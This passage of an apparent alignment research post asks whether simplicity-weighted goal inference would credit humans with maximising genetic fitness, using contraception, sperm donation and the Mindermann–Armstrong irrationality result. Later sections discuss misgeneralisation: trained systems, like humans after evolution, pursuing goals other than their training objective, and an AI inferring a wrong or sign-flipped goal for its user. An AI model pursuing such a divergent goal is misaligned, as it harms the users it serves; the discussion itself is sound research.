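Daniel Vining argued in 1986 that the relationship between wealth and reproduction was the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology. If people use resources to spread their genes, the rich should have more children. They did in many traditional societies, but in modern ones the relationship had weakened or reversed.

Later research has revised this picture for men. In the Uppsala study, Goodman and colleagues found that men from high-status families had more children than men from low-status families, mainly because they were less likely to be childless. In 2008, Daniel Nettle and Thomas Pollet reported a similar pattern for income among British men. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compared brothers, which removes many differences in family background. Men in the lowest category of cognitive ability had 0.58 fewer children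 than men with an IQ of 100, while those in the highest category had 0.14 more.

Women often show the opposite pattern. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* found that, among Chilean women past reproductive age, those in higher social positions had fewer children.

The findings about men weaken Vining's argument that status no longer helps people reproduce. But like the Yomut figures, they compare men with one another, so they are little evidence that any particular man maximises his fitness. For example, a surgeon with two children has more than his unemployed brother with one, but he might have been able to support eight.

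### Opportunities that hardly anyone takes

A man can have eight children on an ordinary income by donating sperm, because other people pay to raise them. A child he never meets counts as much towards his fitness as one he brings up. Sperm banks pay donors, but they could charge them a fee if most men wanted above all to spread their genes.

Many sperm banks reject more than nine applicants out of ten, and donors have to make regular visits. Still, suppose a man has a 5 per cent chance of acceptance and accepted donors father 20 children on average. Applying would then give him one expected child, more than half as many as the average person in the Uppsala study had in a lifetime. A woman can donate eggs, but each donation requires hormone injections and a minor operation, so she can't have nearly as many children this way.

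When few men apply to sperm banks, a particular man could increase his fitness by applying. If every man applied, the banks would have far more sperm than they could use, but that doesn't affect the comparison, because the rule varies only his own policy.

A few men have fathered very large numbers of children by donating sperm. In 2023, a court in The Hague ordered a Dutch musician to stop donating after he had fathered more than 500 children. Dutch guidelines limit each donor to 25.

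The rule might well return fitness for someone like him. A rival policy can't match 500 children by accident, since anyone following it has to pass medical checks, win the trust of hundreds of women and evade the limits for years. He therefore gets more performance bits than a father of two, because far fewer of the simple policies could match him. He doesn't get 250 times as many, because repetition adds little with a simplicity-weighted ξ.

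Donating may also serve his values, since he could enjoy the attention or want to help childless couples. The comparison between fitness and his values then depends on the parts of his life that have little to do with reproduction, such as a love of travel or the guitar, and on what he would do if these conflicted with having more descendants. For example, he might stop donating if it meant never playing music again. If he would mostly choose more descendants, and his values take many more bits to write out than fitness does, simplicity-weighted inference would conclude that he maximises fitness. That conclusion wouldn't carry over to people who have never considered donating.

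### Would a small change in psychology make a large difference?

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares concedes that there is a reasonable counterargument to his view, which is that no psychologically small change would dramatically increase a person's fitness, because natural selection should already have made any such change. If this is right, people could be the best fitness maximisers among minds similar to theirs, even though a very different mind would do better. Soares replies that living as a human still doesn't feel like living as a fitness maximiser.

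In his comment, Turner argued that the concession is false if "small" refers to high-level traits, such as how likely someone is to cheat on a partner when they know about a particular opportunity. He thinks evolution can't adjust such traits directly, because the genes that build a child's brain can't refer to ideas the child has yet to learn, such as that of a fertility clinic. A change that is easy to describe in psychological terms could therefore be very hard for a mutation to produce.

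The concession also assumes that selection has had enough time. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, only two or three generations ago, so selection can't yet have adjusted people to it. One hypothesis in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* is that natural selection never shaped the human mind to choose the best family size.

Adding "never use contraceptives" to a woman's policy might take only 100 bits, because an adult already knows what contraceptives are. But people usually take the pill to avoid having children, so a woman who refused it but still wanted a career, sleep and time to herself might avoid sex or marry later. To get the full increase in fitness, she might also have to care less about those other things, which would be a larger change.

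The Hutterites suggest that the necessary change is within the range of ordinary human psychology. They had no special instinct for fitness, but their upbringing and religion led them to have families of about ten. The change wasn't trivial, though, since a whole community supported it. Sperm donation would be a smaller change. A man with two children could apply to a clinic and keep his marriage, job and hobbies as they are. If the clinic accepted him, he might multiply his fitness several times.

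### What happens to the performance bits

The existence of a better policy close to a person's own doesn't automatically lower b(fitness). Suppose the shortest policy that matches the fitness of Marta, a mother of two, makes the same choices about contraception as she does and takes 50,000 bits. Changing it to refuse contraception brings it to 50,100 bits. The longer policy is less probable, so it alone makes almost no difference to her b(fitness).

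The extra children matter because they allow the policy to be worse at everything else. If it now produces eight children, it could lose 12,100 bits of Marta's judgement and skill, do so badly that only two of the children survive, and still match her. Its length is then 38,000 bits, so b(fitness) is at most about 38,000. Hospitals, schools and social workers make it easier to shorten the policy in this way, because they help keep the children of careless parents alive.

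Policies that match an ordinary father's fitness could be shorter still. If a clinic would accept him, a policy only has to keep him healthy, get him through the screening and have him donate sperm until two children are born. It can leave out what he knows about staying married and raising children. It still has to keep him alive to adulthood, which rules out nearly all random policies, and give him enough language and social skill to convince the clinic.

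The table gives made-up performance figures for four people, assuming that fitness takes 2,000 bits to describe and each person's values take 12,000. The first row uses the earlier assumption that a Dogon mother gets 2,000 more performance bits on her values than on fitness.

| Person | b(fitness) | b(values) | S(fitness) | S(values) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogon mother | 50,000 | 52,000 | 48,000 | 40,000 |
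| Marta, with two children | 38,000 | 52,000 | 36,000 | 40,000 |
| Childless woman who helps no relatives | 0 | 52,000 | −2,000 | 40,000 |
| Donor with 500 children | 49,000 | 54,000 | 47,000 | 42,000 |

Marta and the Dogon mother are equally good at serving their own values. The rule infers human values for Marta and fitness for the Dogon mother because simpler policies can match Marta's fitness more easily than the Dogon mother's. Marta's survival and her care for her children still account for most of her 38,000 bits, and the rule would infer fitness for her too if simpler policies could save only 5,000 bits instead of 12,000.

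If human values take enough bits to write out, the rule will infer that a modern person wants to maximise their fitness, even if they fall far short of doing so. Suppose the values take 62,000 bits, which is near the low end of the earlier estimates. Marta's values then score −10,000, and the rule infers that she wants to maximise her fitness, even though she stopped at two children.

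## Can fitness be rescued by assuming outdated beliefs or limited reasoning?

Marta, the mother of two, falls far short of maximum fitness, but fitness could still be her goal, because people often fail to get what they want. Someone who thinks it is her goal could blame her beliefs and say she acts as a fitness maximiser would in the ancestral environment, the range of conditions in which human traits evolved. Or they could blame her reasoning and say she is bad at turning that goal into actions. Both explanations make the description of Marta longer, so they help only if fitness still scores higher after we subtract the extra bits.

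### What would ancestral beliefs cost?

Goal-directed intelligence, the earlier of Kosoy's measures, allows for mistaken beliefs ζ but penalises their distance from the reference distribution ζ0.

The penalty as she wrote it seems too lenient. It is infinite if ζ rules out something that ζ0 allows, so Marta can't be certain that she lives in the Stone Age. But suppose ζ gives 1/1,024 of its weight to ζ0 and the rest to a Stone Age world. By the standard definition of the divergence, the penalty is then at most 10 bits, however many bits describing that world takes. The penalty would be no larger for the contrived beliefs it was meant to exclude. ADAM, Kosoy's later measure, avoids the problem by counting the length of a description of the beliefs. The estimates below also count this length.

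True beliefs add little to the description length, because anyone who starts with an open mind will learn them from observation. The description has to include any false belief, along with enough initial confidence in it to survive the evidence. That confidence adds little length. Suppose Marta believes that sex always carries a 3 per cent chance of pregnancy, even on the pill, and then has sex 1,000 times on the pill without becoming pregnant. That gives her about 44 bits of evidence against her belief, so roughly 50 bits of initial confidence would be enough to preserve it.

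The number of false beliefs matters more. A fitness maximiser who eats too much sugar might believe that food will soon run out. One who longs for admiration might believe that it brings extra surviving children. Loyalty, curiosity and delight in music would each need a separate false belief, and nobody is sure what the one for music would be. If there are 50 basic desires and each takes 200 bits to describe as a false belief, the beliefs take 10,000 bits. That equals the low estimate for writing out human values, so the fitness explanation would be no shorter.

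A defender of fitness could replace the list with "Marta expects the world to be as it was in Africa 100,000 years ago". Specifying the place and date would take a few hundred bits at most, but the program would also have to specify how expectations about the savannah apply to salaries and telephones, which might take thousands.

In the invented figures used earlier, Marta's values score 40,000. If assuming that Marta holds ancestral beliefs raised her performance on fitness to the Dogon mother's 50,000 bits, fitness would score 48,000 minus the length of the beliefs. It would then score higher than her values if the beliefs took fewer than 8,000 bits. But a program that can point to ancient Africa can also point to Marta's brain. If that shortened the description of her values from 12,000 bits to 5,000, they would score 47,000, and fitness would score higher only if the beliefs took fewer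 than 1,000 bits.

### Contraception

Someone can crave sugar without having any view about famine, so attributing an outdated belief about it to them does little harm. Contraception is different, because people who use it know that it prevents pregnancy and use it for that reason.

Marta pays for her pills and remembers to take one every day. If she thought they had no effect on pregnancy, she would have no reason to take them. She stopped when she wanted her first child, started again after the birth, and stopped again for the second. Her belief about the pill is evidently true, so the false belief would have to be about something else. Perhaps she thinks a third child would endanger the first two and leave her with fewer descendants.

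A !Kung mother who had to carry her youngest child might have had reason to think so. Marta knows that nearly all children in her country survive to adulthood, and she is saving for both of hers to go to university. The program would have to give her a false belief about child survival when she decides whether to have a baby, a true one the rest of the time, and a rule for switching between them.

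The false belief would also have to change with her circumstances. At 22 she must believe that having no children yet is best for her genes, and at 35 that having two is best. If she divorces, remarries and wants a baby with her new husband, she must then believe that three is best. Describing a belief that follows her wishes this closely takes about as many bits as describing the wishes.

Suppose that the pill caused pregnancy instead of preventing it, and that everyone knew.

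| | If the pill prevents pregnancy | If the pill causes pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness maximiser with true beliefs | Takes it rarely, perhaps to space births | Takes it whenever another child would add descendants |
| Fitness maximiser who thinks the pill does nothing | Never takes it | Never takes it |
| Marta | Takes it except when she wants a child | Takes it only when she wants a child |

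*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem about tests of this kind. An observer changes one part of an agent's environment at a time, for example by fixing a variable, reversing it or hiding it from the agent. The agent knows about each change and responds with a new policy. If the agent always does nearly as well as possible, its responses reveal, in almost all cases, an approximately correct causal model of everything that affects its utility.

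The theorem applies only if the observer knows the agent's utility function. If we assume that Marta wants a small family at a time of her choosing, she responds well to every version of the pill, which implies that she understands it. She responds badly if we assume that she wants to maximise fitness, so the theorem then implies nothing about her beliefs. An observer who knows neither her goal nor her beliefs can still explain a strange choice by changing the assumed goal or the assumed beliefs, and has to compare the lengths of these explanations.

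By that standard, contraception alone may not count for much against fitness. Marta's preferences about family size might take only a few hundred bits to describe, so attributing the same choices to false beliefs might also take only a few hundred. Fitness would still keep most of its 8,000-bit advantage. That advantage would disappear if there were dozens of similar cases in which people knowingly do something that won't help their genes, such as leaving their money to a donkey sanctuary or turning down a partner who wants a large family.

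### Which possible worlds count?

A defender of the fitness hypothesis could drop the claim that Marta has false beliefs and argue instead that the modern world should get little weight. The earlier calculations scored people in their actual surroundings. Kosoy and Appel judge a policy by its average result over many hypotheses about the world, weighted by a prior. The prior is the evaluator's, so it needn't match Marta's beliefs.

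Suppose Marta's policy would give her four surviving children in an ancestral world without the pill and two in the modern world. A rival policy that differs only in refusing the pill would give her four in the ancestral world and eight in the modern one. If only the modern world counts, carelessness could lose three quarters of the children under the rival policy and it would still match hers. If ancestral worlds get 99 per cent of the weight, Marta's policy averages 3.98 children and the rival 4.04, so carelessness could lose only about 1.5 per cent. Far fewer crude policies can then match hers on fitness, and she scores nearly as well on it as the Dogon mother.

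Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior, which doesn't favour a world just because humans evolved in one like it. Giving more weight to worlds that resemble the Stone Age would build much of the answer into the method. An AI following PreDCA would also have seen much of the world. If it averaged only over worlds that fit its evidence, all of them would have modern features such as pharmacies.

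Marta's age also matters, because ancestral worlds favour fitness only if her policy starts early enough for her to grow up in them. Under PreDCA, it would start just before the AI began to have any influence, perhaps when she was 35. A 35-year-old accountant who found herself in the Kalahari 50,000 years ago wouldn't know which roots to dig up, and might die before having more children.

### Can we blame the planner?

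The other way to rescue fitness is to blame Marta's planner, the procedure that turns her goal into actions. In his comment on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Alex Flint complains that values can explain visible behaviour in so many ways that people can make it fit almost any value they like. Mindermann and Armstrong had already proved a version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018).

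The model represents a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p takes any reward function and returns a policy. A pair fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is the person's actual policy. The observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works, so watching for longer would add no information.

The first result is that every reward function R fits every policy π. Whatever Marta does, we can pair any goal with a planner that ignores the goal and reproduces her behaviour. This could be disastrous for an AI meant to help her. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever the AI does, there is some reward function on which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

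Mindermann and Armstrong argue that preferring pairs with short descriptions doesn't rule out planners that look contrived, such as one that ignores its goal. Applying the planner p to the goal R produces the policy π, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Yet some useless pairs are hardly any longer than that program. One combines the empty goal with a planner that always follows π. Another combines the degenerate goal of doing what π prescribes with a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. A third reverses the sign of those rewards and uses a planner that takes the action with the lowest.

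Sensible pairs have a similar problem. If (p, R) fits Marta's behaviour, so does a pair in which every reward has the opposite sign and the planner reverses the signs again before it starts. The second pair takes only a few more bits to describe, but it implies that Marta hates her children and looks after them because she acts against her own preferences.

The last part of the argument is Mindermann and Armstrong's conjecture that any pair matching human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong is longer than the useless pairs. Such a pair would have to quantify every bias and account for why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also point out that people disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier opinions, about which choices are rational, and that centuries of work on rationality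 have produced no simple method for separating goals from mistakes.

To apply this to fitness, suppose the shortest program for Marta's policy takes 60,000 bits. The other figures are also invented and omit overheads of a few bits.

| Goal | Planner | Bits for goal | Bits for planner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Follows Marta's policy | 0 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Doing what Marta does | Takes the highest immediate reward | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
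| Human values | Fairly competent | 12,000 | 49,000 | 61,000 |
| The opposite of human values | The same, with signs reversed | 12,000 | 49,000 | 61,000 |
| Fitness | Evolved urges | 2,000 | 60,000 | 62,000 |

Kosoy's rule avoids the absurd goals in this table by assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Marta does very badly at the opposite of her values, so that goal gets hardly any performance bits. The empty goal and the goal of doing what she does both score about zero. Mindermann and Armstrong would call the rule's assumption normative, because nobody could learn it from behaviour alone, and they argue that every method needs such an assumption. Their theorem is compatible with the rule, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to defend fitness by choosing a convenient planner, because without the assumption of competence, the same freedom would let us conclude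 that Marta hates her children.

Even with this assumption, some mistakes may still look like goals. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* raises the concern that human biases are so numerous and systematic that even a very capable framework might fail to distinguish a civilisation's quirks from what people really agree on. If everyone makes the same mistake, a goal that includes it will fit their behaviour better and may take only a few more bits to describe.

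### Would the planner have to contain the values?

The planner in the bottom row of the table has to produce everything Marta does, including comforting a crying child, envying her sister's house and staying up late reading detective novels. It must therefore contain her affection, envy and curiosity, which the defender of fitness had left out of the goal. Including them in the planner adds back the 10,000 bits saved by using fitness as the goal.

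The goal of fitness also has no effect on behaviour in this pair. A planner should return different behaviour when we give it a different goal. If we replaced fitness with a desire to collect stamps, a planner made of evolved urges would still return Marta's behaviour, including her novels and her two children. We could therefore delete fitness and save 2,000 bits, which would leave us with the pair in the first row.

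To avoid this, part of the planner would have to use fitness to work out what to do. For example, if Marta adjusted her help to each relative according to relatedness and their chances of having children, a rule that calculated how much to help from fitness might be shorter than a separate urge for every kind of relative. Fitness would have to save more than 2,000 bits this way to be worth including. Even then, it would have to be compared with human values, which also explain why she helps her nieces.

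A more ambitious planner could take a goal, simulate natural selection for it in ancestral conditions, and return the behaviour of whatever creature evolved. This planner would use fitness, because a different goal would produce a different creature. But the simulation would have to include the accidents that led to human beings, and to Marta in particular. Once it had produced her brain, a few more instructions could read her values from it. Human values would then have a shorter description too, and fitness would be simpler only by the length of those instructions.

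The two rescues can be combined. Mindermann and Armstrong discuss research that treats biases as the best use of limited thinking time. In theory, many biases might be the best available shortcuts for the range of environments our ancestors lived in. They consider this approach extremely difficult in practice, and add that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which is "certainly not the case". They give no argument for that remark, so it can't settle the question here. But they are right that the approach has to start with an assumption about goals, because goals determine what counts as a mistake. Marta's taste for detective novels, for example, is a mistake if her goal is to spread her genes, but not if she wants to enjoy her evenings.

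### Could simplicity be enough after all?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that Mindermann and Armstrong's argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and some combinations are useless. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with a law that lists everything that ever happens, or they could include the whole of history, with laws that do nothing. Yet most people don't conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

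Kokotajlo mainly objects to the conjecture. The useless pairs contain Marta's policy, so each is slightly longer than the shortest program for that policy. If that program works by combining her real goal with her real planner, the real pair is the shortest pair. Showing that the real pair is complicated doesn't rule this out, because her behaviour is complicated too. In the table, the pair with human values would then take 60,000 bits instead of 61,000, and the useless pairs would take a few bits more than 60,000.

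Armstrong answered that the real pair contains more information than the policy does. From the real pair we can work out how far each of Marta's choices falls short of what she wants, while the useless pairs give the same shortfall for every choice. He compared this to compressed files, where a file that unpacks into two complicated and partly unrelated pictures must be larger than one that unpacks into the first picture alone. The real pair could avoid this extra length only if there were a simple way to calculate people's mistakes from their behaviour, and nobody has found one. Kokotajlo thought this assumed what it was meant to prove, because if the shortest program for the policy already computes the real pair along the way, the second picture adds almost no length.

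Kokotajlo is right that the conjecture remains unproved, but his comparison with physics is less convincing for the pair with reversed signs. He says that adding a pointless double negation makes any theory slightly longer, so simplicity still favours the original. But if it adds only 5 bits, the odds are 32 to 1. An AI that chose the wrong version of Marta's goal would try to make her miserable, whereas choosing the wrong version in physics hardly matters because both versions make the same predictions.

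A commenter suggested including what people say about themselves, such as "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now", because such statements seem to show directly which choices are mistakes. Armstrong replied that making a statement is another action, and that we can't learn people's goals from it without assuming something about when they tell the truth.

Kokotajlo himself suspects that simplicity isn't enough. He prefers a prior that also penalises long computations, though Armstrong says the result about the planner with no goal holds for such a prior too. Kokotajlo also describes a man who claims to care about the poor but donates little, and does so conspicuously and to ineffective charities. We could say that he cares about the poor and add an excuse for each failure, or that he wants people to think he cares. The second explanation is shorter, and Kokotajlo is inclined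 to think it might be true for that reason.

The same argument seems to weaken the case for rescuing fitness by assuming outdated beliefs or limited reasoning. If we assume Marta wants to spread her genes, we need separate explanations for the pill, the novels and the money she gives to strangers. Even if Kokotajlo is right that the shortest program for her behaviour uses her real goal, that program must produce her attachments and tastes somewhere, and no part of it obviously needs to track how far her genes spread.

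### Soares's offers

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares imagines a milder offer than having someone kill you and rebuild your atoms. Someone would replace your enjoyment of art and beautiful scenery with a module that serves your genes in the same way. The module would use reasoning to find the safe places with plenty of food that the old feeling drew you to, and would see further ahead. The operation would also make you more attractive, by exactly enough to make up for any potential partners put off by your lack of interest in art. Soares would refuse. He asks readers who want to protest whether they are really counting their future offspring and those of their relatives.

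Nobody has ever received this offer. A method that scores only what people have done, such as Ramachandran and Amir's, therefore has no refusal to score. It could include people's statements that they would refuse, but saying so sacrifices little, and a fitness maximiser might say it to seem cultured.

PreDCA can count the refusal because it scores the whole policy, including responses to situations that never occurred. In Kosoy and Appel's definition, a policy's result in each possible world depends only on its responses to what happens there. Marta's refusal therefore affects her result only in worlds where someone makes the offer, and the effect on her average depends on how probable those worlds are and how much she would lose.

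Refusing the offer to rebuild her atoms could reduce Marta's expected fitness enormously. Suppose such offers occur in one world in a million, and that the new entity would produce ten billion children for her. Accepting would then add 10,000 children to her average, compared with the two she has in most worlds. A policy that kept her alive and accepted the offer could beat hers on fitness even if it neglected almost everything else, so her performance bits for fitness would fall sharply. However, Kosoy often assumes that utility has an upper limit. If the program for fitness stopped counting at 20 children, the offer would add only about 0.00002 to Marta's average and would hardly matter.

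Rare offers can also make Marta do worse by her own values. Soares would accept an entity that served his considered values, but Marta might refuse one that served hers. Refusing would serve her values if she did it because she wants to go on living, but if she refused out of confusion, a policy that accepted might serve them far better than she does.

If a stranger offers to kill Marta for the good of her genes, a sensible fitness maximiser in her place would also refuse, because the stranger is probably lying. Soares stipulates that the offer is real, but Marta's policy can respond only to what she sees and hears. We can therefore learn about her goal from her refusal only in worlds where she has excellent evidence that the offer is real, for instance because she has watched it work for thousands of her neighbours.

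Even then, a defender of fitness could say that brain surgery would have been deadly in the ancestral environment, or that people's planners are biased towards the status quo. The opposite offer would test both explanations. Suppose the same surgeon could make Marta enjoy scenery more, but would also make her slightly worse at finding food and safety. Fear of surgery or status quo bias would make her refuse this offer too, whereas a love of beauty could lead her to accept it and refuse the first. People already do something similar without surgery when they spend their evenings learning to enjoy opera.

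## Does it matter that natural selection shaped the people being scored?

AI researchers often compare natural selection to training. Training repeatedly adjusts a neural network and keeps the adjustments that raise some measured score, much as natural selection keeps the mutations whose carriers leave more copies of them. In this comparison, fitness is the training objective and humans are the product.

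Soares uses the comparison as a warning, in a passage quoted in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue between Jacob Cannell and a writer called TekhneMakre. Selection favoured fitness in apes for millions of years, yet when their descendants became able to reason about fitness, they invented condoms. A trained AI might likewise end up pursuing something other than what its developers trained it for. (Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* deals with a related argument about sudden jumps in ability, and replies that the human jump happened for reasons specific to evolution.)

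Soares's warning depends on people not wanting to maximise fitness. If simplicity-weighted inference concluded that they want to, either his main example or the inference would be wrong.

### What a goal inferrer sees

The score b(U) − K(U) has no term for how an agent came to exist. Suppose a breeder on another planet wanted good violinists and happened to produce a woman with Marta's policy, in surroundings just like Marta's. Every goal, including fitness and violin playing, would score the same for both women, even though natural selection shaped Marta for fitness and the breeder bred the other woman for violin playing.

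We could bring history in by describing fitness as "whatever the process that built this brain selected for", but the description of fitness is probably short already, so this would shorten it little. A program that can point to that process can also point to Marta's brain, which shortens the description of her values too.

Evolutionary history does matter indirectly. It gives a researcher who can test only a few goals a good reason to include fitness, although the formal rule doesn't need that reason because it considers every computable goal. It also explains why fitness scores well. Ancestors whose behaviour served fitness badly left fewer descendants, so Marta inherited tendencies to avoid cliffs, seek food and respond to crying babies. A creature without that history would be unlikely to score tens of thousands of bits on fitness. But selection tuned these tendencies to past conditions,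 and they may serve fitness much less well in new ones.

### Watching people only in ancestral conditions

Researchers trained a program to steer a mouse through mazes in which the cheese always lay in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. In the training mazes, "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" score the same number of performance bits, so an inferrer would choose whichever was shorter to describe. Watching more runs in those mazes wouldn't help it tell the two goals apart. Knowing that the researchers had rewarded the mouse for reaching cheese would have suggested the wrong goal.

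An inferrer that had seen only people without contraceptives could make a similar mistake. In the invented figures for the Dogon mother, fitness beats her values by 8,000 bits. The inferrer would then predict that women offered the pill would use it only to space births, that men would compete for places at sperm banks, and that families would grow as child mortality fell. Modern birth rates and sperm banks' payments to donors show that all three predictions are wrong.

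An observer who knew a woman's whole policy wouldn't make these predictions, because the policy already includes what she would do with a pill. But an AI that used the rule to decide how to help her could still choose fitness as her goal, and would then try to spread her genes.

Kaj Sotala, who has criticised the usual evolutionary analogy, thinks contraception changed less than people suppose. Foragers without it limited their families by infanticide. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Sotala concludes that people have always weighed children against food, safety and other concerns, and still do. If he is right, an inferrer could have learned much about human values before the pill existed. But it would have needed cases in which parents raised fewer children than they could have, because infanticide sometimes lets more children survive overall.

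In 2025, after reviewing a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, the philosopher William MacAskill argued to the AI safety researcher Max Harms that natural selection had no aim of producing creatures that would keep maximising fitness in new environments. AI developers can aim for the equivalent, he argued, by watching a system in many environments, including some chosen to expose its faults. Harms accepted the difference but doubted that companies would be careful enough. He wanted developers to train a system in varied environments, test it in new ones, and start again if it failed.

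Some conditions are hard to recreate in a test. A participant in a related discussion pointed out that we can't find out how someone would behave as emperor of the galaxy, because they wouldn't believe the test was real. Fitness and human values are easier to tell apart, since the contraceptive pill has already put hundreds of millions of people in conditions where the two goals would lead to different choices.

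### Did selection have an objective?

Sotala also denies that selection was optimising for fitness. He imagines someone breeding 100 moths for a light colour. The breeder lets all the light moths reproduce, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If every breeding moth contributes 100 sperm or eggs, each copy of the light variant leaves 45 copies on average and each copy of the dark variant leaves 32.5. These averages are the variants' fitnesses, and they measure how strongly the breeder favoured light moths, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming at fitness.

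Sotala thinks the same is true of natural selection. In England, birds ate the moths that were easiest to see, so selection favoured light moths, then dark ones when soot blackened the trees, then light ones again when the air cleared. In his view, selection had a series of targets, and fitness only measured how strongly selection pushed towards each one.

A commenter replied that cause and effect are reversed between the two cases. Light moths leave more offspring because the breeder prefers them, whereas dark moths in nature become common because they leave more offspring on sooty trees. Survival and reproduction therefore seem closer to being the objective than any colour does.

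The commenter has the stronger argument, at least by the standards of goal inference. "Whatever leaves more copies here" is a shorter description of what selection favours than a list of colours and dates, and it also applies to beaks and livers. But Sotala is right that selection doesn't reliably raise the fitness of a population. In his example, some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. The first trees do well, but once every plant has a trunk, they all put energy into wood that they could have put into fruit, and they leave fewer offspring than the bushes did.

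Another writer argues that "optimise" has two meanings in this debate. A chess program that predicts the results of its moves and picks the best is maximising deliberately. Selection has shaped some cicadas to emerge every 17 years, because so many emerge at once that predators can't eat them all, while a cicada that comes out a year early is likely to be eaten. But no cicada is trying to maximise anything. On this view, it is unsurprising that people shaped by selection to reproduce don't deliberately maximise fitness.

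Goal inference doesn't draw this distinction directly, because it scores as-if maximisation, but it does limit the credit a cicada can get. With a simplicity-weighted ξ, the length of an agent's own policy limits its performance bits, and "come out after 17 years" is a short policy. A human's policy is much longer, so the limit is much higher.

### Do eight billion people count as success?

Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that human evolution is an example of training that worked. He measures success by the number of copies of human genes, and estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape species. He says that human brains have been reshaping the world to suit human desires for roughly the last 10,000 years, and that human numbers have risen enormously, so any gap between those desires and fitness can't have mattered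 much. If intelligence usually led animals to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders had died out.

He doesn't see people without children as a problem, because he is concerned with the species. Under selection, many variants arise and most fail, and in many species only a small fraction of individuals reproduce.

TekhneMakre replies that selection mostly favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool, which needn't make the pool larger. In an invented example, suppose women without gene A average 2.2 children while the gene is rare, and carriers always have 0.1 more than non-carriers. As A spreads, it lowers everyone's family size, by 0.4 once all women carry it. A still takes over because carriers keep their advantage, but the average falls from 2.2 to 1.9 and the population starts to shrink. A gene with the opposite effects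 would disappear even though it would make the population grow.

Cannell answers that groups and species also compete, which limits such genes, and that humans are successful by any reasonable measure. TekhneMakre accepts some selection between groups but thinks that nearly all of the selection that shaped humans happened within the gene pool. Any process would count as a success if we could choose a spectacular result and then decide that the process had been aimed at it.

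They also disagree about whether it matters why someone fails to reproduce. Cannell thinks it makes no difference whether an individual died young or decided against children. TekhneMakre asks whether the person would obviously have had more children if they had tried, and thinks many people would have. TekhneMakre cites contraception, most men's lack of interest in donating sperm, and revulsion at the idea of a humanity made up entirely of copies of TekhneMakre.

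TekhneMakre's question is closer to that of goal inference, because performance bits depend on what other policies would have achieved with the same body. Human population growth is weak evidence about goals, since farming and medicine help people with almost any goal. People grew wheat because they were hungry and built hospitals because they didn't want their children to die. The performance bits from farming and medicine therefore largely cancel out when we compare fitness with human values.

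By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre has stopped calling humans "misaligned" with evolution, arguing that evolution doesn't plan and has no preferences about the distant future. TekhneMakre proposes the term "selection-misaligned" for an agent that tries to achieve something other than what it was selected for. Cannell still regards evolution as an optimiser, because it pushes populations in a consistent direction.

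### A person, a lineage, a species or selection itself

Much of this disagreement is about what to score. MacDermott and colleagues designed their measure of goal-directedness to apply to any variables in a causal model, so an observer could use it to score one woman's decisions or those of everyone alive. Kosoy's rule is just as flexible if we apply the random policy to different sets of controls.

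When we score one person, b(fitness) depends on how well she uses her own opportunities. In the earlier figures, b(fitness) was 50,000 for the Dogon mother and 38,000 for Marta.

Suppose we score Marta's maternal line over the last 1,000 generations, as though one policy had controlled each woman in turn. Every woman in the line raised a daughter who had children. The line doesn't get 1,000 times as many bits as one woman, because a rival can run the same program in every body. But that program has to work through ice ages, famines and epidemics, nearly always without hospitals, so b(fitness) is probably closer to the Dogon mother's figure than to Marta's. Marta's use of the pill affects only one generation in 1,000.

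We are considering this line only because it survived, which inflates the result a little. If a third of equally capable women in each generation had no daughter who went on to have children, a line with the same skill would have had about one chance in 2^585 of lasting this long. The result therefore includes about 585 bits that come from luck. Scoring expected fitness instead of actual fitness would remove them.

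If fitness means a larger share of the human gene pool, humanity as a whole can't do well or badly at it, because the shares always add up to one. Every policy gets the same result, so b(fitness) is zero. Cannell avoids this by counting total copies, but that is a different goal, roughly "let there be many people".

Humanity would score many bits on that goal, since a random policy controlling everyone would probably leave them all lying down until they died. But it could have scored higher. If the 2.5 billion people alive in 1950 had multiplied as fast as the Hutterites had over the previous 70 years, there would have been about 48 billion by 2020, assuming there was enough food. A policy that produced families of that size could do worse in other ways and still reach a population of eight billion.

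Cannell also says that a population can serve a goal well even when hardly any of its members do, because their differences average out. This may be true, but then we couldn't infer what Marta wants from a high score for humanity. Kosoy's AI is supposed to help one user, so it would have to score that user.

The last option is to score selection itself. Its observations would be births and deaths, and its actions would be changes in how common each gene is. Under its policy, each variant becomes more common in proportion to the copies its carriers leave. This policy is very simple, even though its results look extraordinarily skilful. If a program for it takes 300 bits, b(fitness) can't be much more than 300. Fitness takes at least 500 bits to describe on the earlier estimate, so the score would be negative. Adding a penalty for computation would make little difference, because even 10^40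 births would add only about 133 bits at one bit per doubling.

The rule therefore wouldn't attribute the goal of fitness to natural selection, although it might attribute it to a Dogon mother. This fits TekhneMakre's view that evolution isn't an agent. The complexity of an eye or a brain comes from the long interaction between a simple procedure and a complicated world, and under the rule, complexity that the world supplies adds little to a procedure's score.

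### Could later generations become fitness maximisers?

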